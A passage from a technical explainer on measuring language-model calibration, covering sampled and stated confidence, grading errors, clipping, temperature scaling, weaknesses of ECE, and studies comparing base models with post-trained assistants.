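5. Take that group's share of the samples as the confidence.
6. Grade the answer against the key.

The sampler divides the logits by the temperature before it picks a token. At temperature 1, it samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, which usually makes the samples agree more and raises the measured confidence. At temperature 0, the sampler always picks the most likely token, so all samples should be the same and this method would report 100% confidence for every question.

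Ten samples for the question about Australia might look like this:

| Reply | Samples | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 3 | Sydney |
| "It's Sydney." | 2 | Sydney |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | 1 | Sydney |
| "Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "Canberra, in the ACT" | 1 | Canberra |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | Melbourne |

Sydney has six of the ten samples, so the answer is Sydney and the confidence is 60%. The answer is wrong, so the own-answer loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. We can also estimate the reference loss from the Canberra group as −ln 0.3 = 1.20, without access to log-probabilities. If we had grouped the samples by exact wording, the top answer would still be "Sydney", but the confidence would be only 30%.

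Small samples overstate the largest group's share. Suppose a model is evenly split between one right and one wrong answer. Its accuracy is 50%, but one group is usually larger by chance, and the larger group's share averages 62% with ten samples and 56% with 50. With ten samples, a perfectly calibrated model can therefore seem overconfident by 12 percentage points on such questions.

Sampling many replies to each question uses a lot of tokens. Müller and colleagues report that reasoning models' replies to GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, averaged 4,194 tokens. At that length, fifty samples would take about 210,000 tokens for a single question.

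Semantic confidence also rests on the assumption, stated by Matta and colleagues, that the variation between samples matches the model's uncertainty about the answer. A model that repeats the same misconception every time gets a confidence of 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues found the opposite problem in base models that reasoned step by step through school mathematics. The models' most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples, so they were underconfident by this measure.

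The measured confidence also depends on whether refusals count. Matta and colleagues exclude them, along with replies that hit the length limit. If eight of 16 replies are refusals and six of the other eight agree, the confidence is 75% with refusals excluded and 38% with them included. Either rule is defensible, but a model that refuses often will look more confident when refusals are excluded.

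A user doesn't always see the most common answer. Someone who asks once about Australia has a 40% chance of getting a reply other than Sydney. To evaluate single replies, one can grade each sample separately and take its confidence to be the share of samples that agree with it.

### Stated confidence

The easiest approach is to ask the model how confident it is. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) had each model give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Another model then extracted the answers and scores and graded the answers. This method works for almost any task because the score is meant to be the probability that the answer is correct. However, the score may not match the model's internal probabilities.

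Small changes in the prompt's wording can alter the result. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, o3 had an accuracy of 97% and an average stated confidence of 84%. When Han and colleagues also asked it to explain its confidence score, it gave no explanation, but its average confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24% to 9%, while accuracy stayed the same.

A low calibration error doesn't prove that a model's stated confidence scores carry information. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, o3 had a calibration error of 34%, far below o1's 83%. When Han and colleagues replaced o3's confidence scores with random numbers from 0 to 100, the error was about the same, at 36%.

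Stated scores also tend to bunch at a few high, round values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) spreads them out by replacing each digit with its expected value under the model's probabilities. Suppose a model writes 95, having given the first digit a 70% probability of being 9 and 30% of being 8, and the second an 80% probability of being 5 and 20% of being 0. The expected digits are 8.7 and 4, so the score becomes 10 × 8.7 + 4 = 91. This method treats the two digits as independent and again needs log-probabilities.

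Confidence expressed in words, such as "I'm fairly sure", has to be converted to a number before computing a loss. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several ways to convert it, including human ratings of each phrase, and warns that such phrases may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model knows.

Studies disagree about which source is best. Matta and colleagues compared three of them on 1,500 hard factual questions, using a Qwen reasoning model. Agreement among samples had a calibration error of 0.25, against 0.70 for the True/False check and 0.78 for stated confidence. (Their measure is the root mean square of the gaps, so large gaps count for more than in ECE.) Müller and colleagues also found that only agreement among samples was well calibrated. Neither stated nor token-based confidence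 is better in general. Hsiao prefers stated confidence for recent GPT models that judge other models' texts, while Kim and Kang found that changing only the prompt for the token score reversed the ranking in 8 of 20 cases. A comparison between two versions of a model should therefore use the same source, prompt and number of samples for both.

### Grading

Besides a confidence, every method needs a judgment of whether each answer is correct. Errors in these judgments can create a gap between loss and accuracy that is not caused by the model's confidence.

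Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 of them are right. Its log loss is 0.50 and its ECE is 0. A grader that requires an exact match rejects ten of the right answers because they say "the United States" where the answer key has "USA". Measured accuracy falls to 70%, log loss rises to 0.64 and ECE rises to 0.10, so the model looks overconfident. In Kim and Kang's experiments, exact match gave accuracies 0.106 lower on average than a looser rule, which accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. They left out one set of questions, TruthfulQA, where exact match put accuracy below 5%.

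Loose grading rules undercount errors because they accept replies that should fail. For example, "Either Sydney or Canberra" passes if the rule only checks that the reply contains the reference answer, "Canberra".

Model judges handle different wordings better, but they also make mistakes, which matter most when the model being graded is nearly always right. On GSM8K, o1 stated about 100% confidence and had an accuracy of 96%. Han and colleagues consider the test saturated and attribute some of the remaining errors to the answer key or the judge, so grading mistakes may explain part or even most of the 4-point gap. Reading the high-confidence "errors" by hand is the quickest way to find out, and there are usually few of them.

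Questions with several valid answers also distort the confidence. Asked to name a large Australian city, a model might say Sydney 40% of the time, Melbourne 35% and Brisbane 25%. Every answer is right, but the model's semantic confidence is 40%, so it looks underconfident. If the key lists only Brisbane, the model's top answer counts as wrong and the reference loss is 1.39, although the model has made no mistake. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem because there is no single target whose probability can be measured. For short-answer questions, it helps to list every valid answer in the key or to rewrite the question so that only one answer is valid.

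### Infinite loss, clipping and the Brier score

If a model states 100% confidence and is wrong, its own-answer loss is −ln(1 − 1) = −ln 0, which is infinite, so the average loss is infinite too. The same happens when all the samples agree on a wrong answer or, for reference loss, when no sample contains the correct answer.

The usual remedy is clipping, which moves any confidence above a limit such as 99% down to that limit, and any confidence below 1% up to 1%. The loss is then finite, but it depends on the limit. Compare an old model that is right 95% of the time and always states 99% with a new one that is right 96% of the time and always states 100%:

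| Upper limit | Log loss, old model | Log loss, new model |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 99.9% | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 99.9999% | 0.24 | 0.55 |

Accuracy improves whether the limit is 99% or 99.9%, but log loss improves only with the 99% limit and gets worse with the other. The answers and stated confidences are the same in both cases, so the apparent gap between loss and accuracy comes entirely from the choice of limit.

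The limit should therefore reflect how finely the source can measure confidence, and testers should fix it before they see any results. A model that outputs whole percentages can't express anything between 99% and 100%, so 99.5% is a sensible limit. For semantic confidence, a limit half a sample short of 100% is reasonable, which means 95% for ten samples and 99% for 50. Token probabilities rarely need clipping, because softmax never gives exactly zero, although rounding can. Reporting how many answers the limit affected and how many of those were wrong is also useful, because the score no longer distinguishes between degrees of certainty beyond the limit.

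The Brier score needs no limit, because a wrong answer at 100% confidence scores exactly 1. It is 0.049 for the old model and 0.040 for the new one. Having a fixed maximum makes it the safer main score for stated confidence, for small numbers of samples, and for answer keys that may contain errors. However, it barely distinguishes extreme errors. A wrong answer scores 0.980 at 99% confidence and 0.9998 at 99.99%, while its log loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. Log loss is better when the confidences come from token probabilities, the key is reliable, and a mistake at 99.99% would be much worse than one at 99%.

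## Testing whether the gap is miscalibration

A model's log loss can be high because its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. It can also be high because the model is equally confident in answers it knows and answers it guesses, even if that confidence matches its overall accuracy. Only the first is miscalibration. To measure how much of the loss comes from miscalibration, one can adjust the model's confidence without changing its answers and see how far the loss falls.

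### The calibration part and the refinement part

Let c be the model's confidence in an answer, and a(c) the share of correct answers among all those with confidence c. The expected value of any proper scoring rule is the sum of two averages over the questions:

expected loss = average of d(c, a(c)) + average of e(a(c))

The average of d is the calibration part. It is zero if confidence always equals the share of correct answers. The average of e is the refinement part, which is the loss the model would still have if it reported a(c) instead of c. With a short for a(c), the formulas are:

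| Score | d, for the calibration part | e, for the refinement part |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | a ln(a/c) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − c)) | −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) |
| Brier score | (c − a)² | a(1 − a) |

These formulas apply to own-answer loss. For reference loss with several options, c becomes the list of option probabilities and a(c) becomes the list of how often each option is correct.

Forecasters have split the Brier score in this way since the 1960s. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues give the split a more practical reading. Consider every possible rule for replacing one confidence figure with another, such as "report 70% whenever the model reports 90%". The calibration part is the loss that the best of these rules removes, and the refinement part is the loss that remains:

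calibration part = loss before adjustment − loss after the best adjustment

Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answer to every yes/no question and is right on 70% of them.

- Its log loss is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.765.
- Always saying 50% would give 0.693.
- Adjusting its confidence to 70% gives −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611.

Before the adjustment, the model's log loss is 0.765, worse than the 0.693 it would get by assigning 50% to every answer, even though it answers correctly more often than chance. The adjustment removes 0.765 − 0.611 = 0.154, so about a fifth of the loss was miscalibration. The remaining 0.611 is refinement loss, which no change to the confidence figures can reduce. The Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.21, so miscalibration accounted for 0.04 of it.

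### Equal accuracy, different loss

A model can have a higher log loss than another model with the same accuracy without being overconfident.

A model that assigns 70% probability to its answer on every yes/no question and is right on 70% of them has a loss of 0.611. Another model assigns 100% to its answers on two fifths of the questions and gets all of those right. On the rest, it assigns 50% and gets half right. Its accuracy is also 0.4 + 0.3 = 70%, but its loss is 0.6 × 0.693 = 0.416.

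Both models are perfectly calibrated, so recalibrating them would not improve either one. The whole gap of 0.195 is a difference in refinement. The model with the lower loss is more confident on questions it is more likely to answer correctly, while the always-70% model gives every question the same confidence, even if it could distinguish them.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes this as information lost when a model reduces everything it has about a question to one score. Recalibration can't recover that information, because the easy questions and the guesses both get the same score of 70%. The paper recommends recalibrating to reduce the calibration part of the loss, and improving the score itself if the lost information accounts for most of the loss. With a language model, switching to another source of confidence may be enough. For example, agreement among samples might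 separate the easy questions from the guesses even if the stated confidence doesn't.

### Temperature scaling

Nobody knows a(c) exactly, so testers have to estimate the best adjustment from a limited number of questions. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose, is the simplest common method. It divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax:

p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

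If T is above 1, the probabilities move closer together, and if T is below 1, they move further apart. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's top choice and its accuracy don't change. To choose T, one minimizes the log loss on a set of questions with known answers. A fitted T above 1 indicates that the model was overconfident overall. (The sampling temperature from the previous section is the same division, but its purpose is to vary the text, whereas here T changes only the reported confidence.)

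In the yes/no example, 90% corresponds to a logit difference of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and 70% corresponds to a difference of 0.85, so T = 2.20/0.85 = 2.59. This calculation needs only the confidence, so it also works for a model whose logits aren't available.

Temperature scaling fits a single number, so it has little risk of fitting noise, but it can't correct some errors. Suppose a model is 90% confident on half the questions and gets 70% of them right, and is 60% confident on the other half and gets 80% right. The best adjustment lowers the 90% to 70% and raises the 60% to 80%, which reduces the loss by 0.123. Temperature scaling has to move both in the same direction. At best, it lowers 90% to 75% and 60% to 55%, which reduces the loss by 0.051.

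A more common problem arises with confidence in free-text answers to hard questions. If a model says 90% and is right 30% of the time, its confidence should fall to 30%, but even an enormous T only brings it down to 50%. Platt scaling, an older method, solves this by adding an offset b:

new log-odds = (old log-odds)/T + b

where the log-odds of a confidence c are ln(c/(1 − c)). Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, compared dozens of adjustment methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tables of data and images. Platt scaling applied to log-odds was among the three best methods for questions with two outcomes. They did not test language models, but whether an answer is right or wrong is also a question with two outcomes, so Platt scaling is a reasonable default for own-answer confidence.

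### The before-and-after test

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, propose measuring miscalibration by adding an adjustment and seeing how much the score improves. They call the improvement calibration loss, and also report it as a percentage of the original loss. For a language model the procedure could be:

1. Collect the model's confidence and the correct answer for each question, always with the same prompt and the same source of confidence.
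2. Split the questions at random into two halves. Variants of the same question belong in the same half.
3. Fit T, and an offset if needed, on one half by minimizing log loss.
4. On the other half, calculate the log loss with the original confidences and with the adjusted ones, and subtract.
5. Draw questions from that other half at random, with replacement, until there are as many as before, and recalculate the difference. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

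Swapping the halves and averaging the two results makes better use of a small test set. The interval in step 5 treats T as fixed. Resampling the fitting half too, and refitting T each time, would include the uncertainty about T.

For the model that assigns 90% confidence and is right on 70% of questions, 100 questions in the scoring half would give an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.27 around the drop of 0.154. With 1,000 questions, the interval would be about 0.12 to 0.19. A test with 100 questions can therefore show that this model is miscalibrated, but it gives only a very rough estimate of how badly.

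The split matters because an adjustment can fit noise in the questions used to choose it. Ferrer and Ramos demonstrated this on 400 artificial examples with perfectly calibrated probabilities. They used histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin. When they fitted and scored it on the same examples, the original probabilities falsely appeared miscalibrated. Scoring on separate examples showed that binning had made the probabilities worse.

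A drop in loss on separate questions is strong evidence of miscalibration. No adjustment can reduce the refinement part, so apart from sampling noise, any improvement must come from the calibration part, as Berta and colleagues point out in *CalArena*. Finding no drop is weaker evidence of good calibration, since the adjustment may have been the wrong kind. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured drop is on average a lower bound on the true calibration part. The paper also estimates how loose the bound is, using classifiers for tabular data with three or more classes and artificial labels, so that the true error was known. For the calibration part of the Brier score, a more flexible method than temperature scaling recovered a median of only 30% of the true figure, and temperature scaling recovered less than half of that. If temperature scaling produces no drop,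 it is therefore worth trying at least one other adjustment before calling the model calibrated.

Guo and colleagues' results from 2017 show what the test looks like on real networks. They fitted T on validation images and measured the log loss on test images from CIFAR-100:

| Network | Error rate | Log loss before | Log loss after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 1.664 | 1.656 | 0.008 |
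| ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 1.498 | 1.044 | 0.454 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 26.5% | 1.013 | 0.903 | 0.111 |

The ResNet and the DenseNet have similar error rates, but their losses differ by 0.484 before temperature scaling and by 0.142 after it. About 70% of the loss gap was therefore miscalibration that temperature scaling could remove. The ResNet's advantage over the old LeNet looks small in the raw losses but is much larger after scaling, because overconfidence had masked most of it.

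Ferrer and Ramos applied the test to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, using the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. With four examples in the prompt, its log loss was slightly worse than that of a system that ignores the review and always reports how common each label is. Adjustment removed 62% of the loss and cut the error rate to less than a quarter of its former level. Temperature scaling can't reduce the error rate, but their adjustment also included an offset for each label, and only the offsets could have changed the answers. GPT-2's main fault was therefore a strong bias towards one label, which lowering its confidence would not have corrected.

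### The two parts during training

Berta and colleagues found that the two parts of the loss reach their lowest points at different times. In an 18-layer image classifier that they trained on CIFAR-10, for example, the refinement part was still improving after the total validation loss had started to rise. For a while, the network was getting better at telling the classes apart, but its growing overconfidence raised the loss by more than this improvement lowered it.

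Their explanation is much the same as the logit growth described earlier. It fits the measurements of Guo and colleagues, who refitted T throughout training and found that the best value kept rising.

The refinement part of the loss can also reach its minimum before the calibration part. Berta and colleagues analysed logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and varied the penalty on large weights instead of the training time. As the penalty weakened, the calibration part reached its minimum first when most input features were about equally informative, but the refinement part did when only a few were informative. A model whose loss is rising may therefore no longer be learning anything useful.

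Plotting each checkpoint's validation loss before and after temperature scaling shows which case applies. If only the unadjusted loss rises, the problem is miscalibration. If both rise, the model is probably losing information as well, although the adjusted loss still includes any miscalibration that temperature scaling can't remove. Berta and colleagues recommend keeping the checkpoint with the lowest adjusted loss. On three image datasets, this gave a lower final test loss than choosing by the unadjusted loss and scaling afterwards, but the results on small tabular datasets were noisy.

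### Other explanations for the gap

A drop in the test shows that confidence and marked correctness disagree. It doesn't show that the model is to blame.

Wrong answer keys, like the grading errors described earlier, can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 99% on yes/no questions and is right on 99% of them, but the key is wrong on a random 5%. Its measured accuracy is then 94.1%, and its log loss is 0.281 instead of 0.056. Adjustment lowers the loss to 0.224, so the test shows miscalibration of 0.057 even though the model is perfectly calibrated. People can check for key errors by reviewing the questions with the largest losses, without seeing the model's answers. They should also review a random sample of the answers marked correct, because otherwise they would find only the key errors that hurt the model.

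Experts may disagree about the answer to an ambiguous question. If 60% of them would answer yes and 40% no, the lowest possible expected log loss on that question is 0.673. A model that assigns yes a probability of 60% is calibrated, and the ambiguity increases only the refinement part of its loss. If the model instead assigns 95% because it has adopted one reading of the question, it looks overconfident. Testers can check for this by having several people answer each question independently, then repeating the comparison on the questions where those people agree.

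A few extreme answers can also account for most of a change in log loss. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of one in a trillion, its loss on that question is 27.6, and five such questions among 1,000 add 0.14 to the average. These may be real and serious errors, but they don't show that the model is overconfident on other questions. Sorting the questions by loss shows how much the worst 1% contribute. Repeating the test with the Brier score also helps. If adjustment improves log loss a lot but the Brier score hardly at all, the problem is mostly in probabilities near 0% or 100%.

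*CalArena* uses the Brier score as its main measure, while Ferrer and Ramos prefer log loss for high-stakes uses.

The answer format can raise the reference loss even if the model's judgement stays the same. Suppose an old version puts 90% on the correct letter and 10% on the wrong one. A new version keeps the same ratio between the letters but starts with a full sentence 40% of the time. The correct letter now gets 54%, and its loss rises from 0.105 to 0.616. Dividing the correct letter's probability by the total for the listed letters, 60%, returns the loss to 0.105. Testers should report that total for both versions and repeat the test with a different format and with the options in a different order.

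Finally, the questions may have changed. A model that assigns 70% probability to each of its answers and gets 70% of last year's questions right has a loss of 0.611. If it gets only half of this year's questions right at the same confidence, its loss is 0.780. The model is overconfident on the new questions even though nobody changed it. Running both versions on the same questions rules out this explanation for a difference between them. The questions used to fit the adjustment should also resemble those used to score it, since Ferrer and Ramos note that a change of data seems to harm calibration more than the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The test is also worth repeating within each subject, because overconfidence in medicine and underconfidence in mathematics can cancel out in the total.

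### Weaknesses of ECE

Most papers report ECE instead of a before-and-after difference. In the earlier example, changing the bins moved the ECE from 0.25 to 0.03. That example used only ten answers, but larger test sets don't entirely remove the problem. Lane lists other defects, including that ECE can jump when a tiny change in confidence moves an answer into a different bin.

Small samples push ECE upwards. Each bin's accuracy differs from its true value by chance, and because ECE adds up absolute gaps, these differences don't cancel. A perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is always 70% has an average ECE of about 0.036 on 100 questions and 0.012 on 1,000. If its confidences vary slightly around 70%, and the 100 answers fall into ten bins of ten, the average ECE is about 0.11. Two equally well-calibrated models can therefore have different ECEs just because they were tested on different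 numbers of questions.

ECE also treats a gap of one percentage point as equally serious everywhere, whereas log loss doesn't:

| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Calibration part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.611 | 0.0002 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.092 | 0.036 |

In the bottom row, miscalibration makes up 39% of the log loss, but the ECE is only 0.01, which would look excellent in most papers. Ferrer and Ramos found an extreme case in a system that decides whether two recordings are of the same speaker. Its top-choice ECE was only 1.8%, but adjustment removed 99.6% of its log loss.

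ECE can fall even when predictions get much worse. When Guo and colleagues applied histogram binning to a 161-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, ECE fell from 6.3% to 4.5%, but the error rate rose from 22.6% to 48.3% and log loss from 0.93 to 1.47. In *CalArena*, binning methods also ranked well on ECE but made the Brier score worse.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that ECE can also fall merely because accuracy rises. If a model always says 95% and its accuracy goes from 60% to 75%, its ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.20. The gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller, but the model is no better at recognizing its mistakes and is still 95% confident in each one.

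Ferrer and Ramos argue that no calibration measure should decide which of two systems is better. One network they tested on CIFAR-10 had a lower log loss than another that they had already recalibrated, even though miscalibration made up a fifth of the first network's loss. Their argument is convincing for choosing between systems, but total loss isn't enough to explain why loss and accuracy have diverged. That requires separately measuring the part of the loss that comes from miscalibration.

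### Measuring only the overconfidence

ECE doesn't distinguish confidence that is too high from confidence that is too low. Ma and colleagues therefore also report positive calibration error (PCE), which uses the same formula but counts only the bins in which average confidence exceeds accuracy:

PCE = Σ (nₘ/N) × (confₘ − accₘ), over bins with confₘ > accₘ

Suppose half of a model's answers have 60% confidence and the other half 95%, and training changes it as follows:

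| | Lower half: confidence, accuracy | Upper half: confidence, accuracy | ECE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60%, 80% | 95%, 75% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After | 80%, 80% | 95%, 65% | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The model's ECE has improved, but its overconfidence has increased by 50%. The quickest check for overconfidence is to subtract overall accuracy from average confidence. Before training, this would have given zero because the calibration errors in the two halves cancelled out.

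When Ma and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B with RLVR, its PCE on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so even with eight samples per problem, the rise in PCE alone would be weak evidence of worse calibration, but the rise in confidence supports the same conclusion.

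Like ECE, PCE can fall just because accuracy rises. For the model whose confidence is always 95%, both fall from 0.35 to 0.20, so it helps to report the average confidence of the wrong answers as well. PCE also depends on how answers are binned, and overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out.

In *V-ECE*, Berta and colleagues avoid bins by splitting the calibration error exactly into an overconfident and an underconfident part. To estimate the overconfident part, they fit a confidence adjustment on some of the answers and score the others with it. For each scored answer whose confidence the adjustment lowers, they subtract the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) from the original confidence. They then add up these differences and divide by the number of all the scored answers. For the model with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, the estimate is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Only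 the direction of each adjustment matters, not its size, so even a crude adjustment can give a good estimate.

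## Comparing a model before and after post-training

The test in the previous section measures how much of a model's loss is due to miscalibration, but it doesn't show what caused it. Finding out whether post-training is responsible requires comparing the assistant with its base model.

### What a fair comparison needs

The comparison should use the same questions, grading and source of confidence for both models, but the prompt is harder to keep constant. A base model only continues text, so testers usually show it a few questions with answers and let it complete the next one. An assistant normally gets its prompt in a chat template, which uses fixed markers to show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. If each model gets its usual prompt, a difference in calibration could come from the training, the template or both.

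Testing the assistant twice separates the two effects:

| Weights | Prompt | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Plain | |
| Assistant | The same plain prompt | Effect of post-training |
| Assistant | Chat template | Effect of the template |

Assistants also tend to write longer answers, which affects any confidence computed from token probabilities. Asking both models for a single-letter answer avoids this, as does grouping sampled answers by meaning.

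Accuracy belongs next to every calibration figure, since a rise in accuracy can lower the ECE on its own.

### GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which used part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI recorded the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the four answer letters on each question, grouped these probabilities into bins, and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The report describes the model before post-training as "highly calibrated" and says that post-training significantly hurt its calibration.

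RLHF also made GPT-4 much more accurate on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. But GPT-4's calibration worsened on a different test, so these results don't show accuracy improving while calibration worsens on the same questions.

Plotting all four options makes overconfidence look smaller than plotting only the chosen one. A model that is certain of every answer and right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.40 on its chosen answers. Over all four options, its ECE is 0.20, because most of the options to which it assigns 0% probability are wrong.

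The two plots also can't separate the effect of the training from that of the prompt. Outsiders can't run a test that would, because OpenAI never publicly released GPT-4's base version.

### Weights and chat templates

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests all three conditions on MMLU with six open-weight models. The researchers measured confidence using the probabilities of the answer letters. Each cell below lists the results for the base model, the assistant with the plain prompt, and the assistant with its chat template, in that order.

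| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8%, 68.8%, 69.1% | 0.066, 0.118, 0.167 | 0.171, 0.189, 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0%, 78.6%, 79.3% | 0.057, 0.080, 0.109 | 0.123, 0.141, 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7%, 69.8%, 73.0% | 0.043, 0.240, 0.242 | 0.171, 0.239, 0.246 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4%, 82.1%, 83.2% | 0.040, 0.113, 0.137 | 0.114, 0.128, 0.143 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5%, 57.0%, 58.1% | 0.062, 0.384, 0.421 | 0.197, 0.381, 0.416 |
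| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0%, 74.4%, 74.5% | 0.103, 0.223, 0.245 | 0.142, 0.226, 0.245 |

All six assistants answered more questions correctly than their base models but had worse Brier scores. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 0.027 of ECE, so the changed weights account for about 83% of the total rise in ECE.

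Miscalibration probably also accounts for most of the rise in the Brier score. The average squared gap between confidence and accuracy can't be smaller than the square of the average gap. For the Qwen3 4B assistant, the average gap is 0.24, so miscalibration contributes at least 0.24², or 0.058, to the Brier score, which rose by 0.075.

Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. It gets 42% of the questions wrong after post-training, and its ECE is 0.42, which is what it would get by being certain of every answer. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but a Brier score of 0.416 is too high for that, so the figures probably refer to the chosen answer.)

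Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other sources of confidence: the True/False check, a stated percentage, and a phrase chosen from a list from "very low" to "very high". This time they asked about each of the four options in turn. With its template, the assistant had a higher ECE than the base model in all 18 combinations of model and method. The template had a less consistent effect, lowering the assistant's ECE in six of the 18.

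### Free-text answers

Multiple-choice letters are a narrow test, since most people ask assistants questions without listing the options. Nakkiran and colleagues measured semantic confidence instead, using models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets:

- GSM8K, the school mathematics problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level mathematics
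- TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions
- SimpleQA, factual questions chosen because they were hard for earlier OpenAI models

Each prompt contained five examples in the desired style: a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. The study included more than 650 tests.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence, so their calibration isn't limited to single-letter answers. Size made little difference, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters did well. However, Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be less well calibrated on datasets like TruthfulQA, because the internet text they learned from repeats the misconceptions those questions test.

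The assistants were much less reliable. Many were miscalibrated, usually overconfident, whichever style they used. On mathematics, reasoning made the base models underconfident. Assistants that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder competition problems.

Base models stayed well calibrated on mathematics as long as they answered immediately, so the subject alone didn't cause the poor calibration. If an experimenter lets the assistant reason but makes the base model answer immediately, the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of post-training.

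### Counting confident errors

ECE averages over all answers, but the most harmful errors are those a model makes with near certainty. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted these errors in five base models and the assistants trained from them. Each model answered 22,267 factual questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying fame, and 9,758 came from TriviaQA. The models always picked the most likely next token, and confidence was the length-normalized probability of the answer. The researchers defined a high-confidence error as a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 95%.

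| Model | Accuracy | High-confidence errors | Share of high-confidence answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
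| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

The number of high-confidence errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35, partly because the assistants gave far more high-confidence answers, correct ones included. The fourth column, calculated from the paper's counts, therefore shows the percentage of high-confidence answers that were wrong. A calibrated model should be wrong on no more than 5% of the answers it gives with at least 95% confidence. All five base models met that standard. The assistants' error rates were three to ten times higher than those of their base models, and the worst assistant was wrong on a quarter of its high-confidence answers.

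Grading mistakes don't explain the result. Two annotators checked 500 of the high-confidence errors without knowing which model had produced them, and confirmed that 493 were factual errors. The errors were most common on subjects whose Wikipedia pages get relatively few visitors.

High-confidence errors increase after post-training in every version of the paper's figures, but the tables differ too much for any particular multiple to be reliable. The base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B has 38 such errors in the main table, 23 in the breakdown by dataset and 63 in the comparison of training stages. Accuracy falls by 8 to 11 percentage points after post-training in the main table but rises in the breakdown by dataset, for example from 32% to 43% for LLaMA-3.1-8B on PopQA. If the main table is right, accuracy and calibration both got worse, rather than moving in opposite directions.

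#### Without the chat template

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the chat template was to blame. Their counts of high-confidence errors were:

| Model | Base | Assistant, chat template | Assistant, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Even without the template, the assistants made 4 to 14 times as many high-confidence errors as the base models. But removing the template eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B, so these counts don't clearly support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the changed weights are responsible for most of the overconfidence.

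The two plain prompts also differed, although the paper calls them identical. The base models got an instruction to reply with only a name, followed by two sample questions with answers, while the assistants got only the question. This difference may have changed the wording and length of their answers, and so their confidence. The MMLU experiment is better evidence on the relative importance of weights and template, because both models got the same plain prompt and the answer was one letter.

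#### When samples agree on a wrong answer

Semantic entropy, another score based on repeated samples, is low if the answers mostly share one meaning and high if they are spread over many. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for assistants, barely better than chance. When they sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a high-confidence error, the assistant repeated the same wrong answer for 68% of them.

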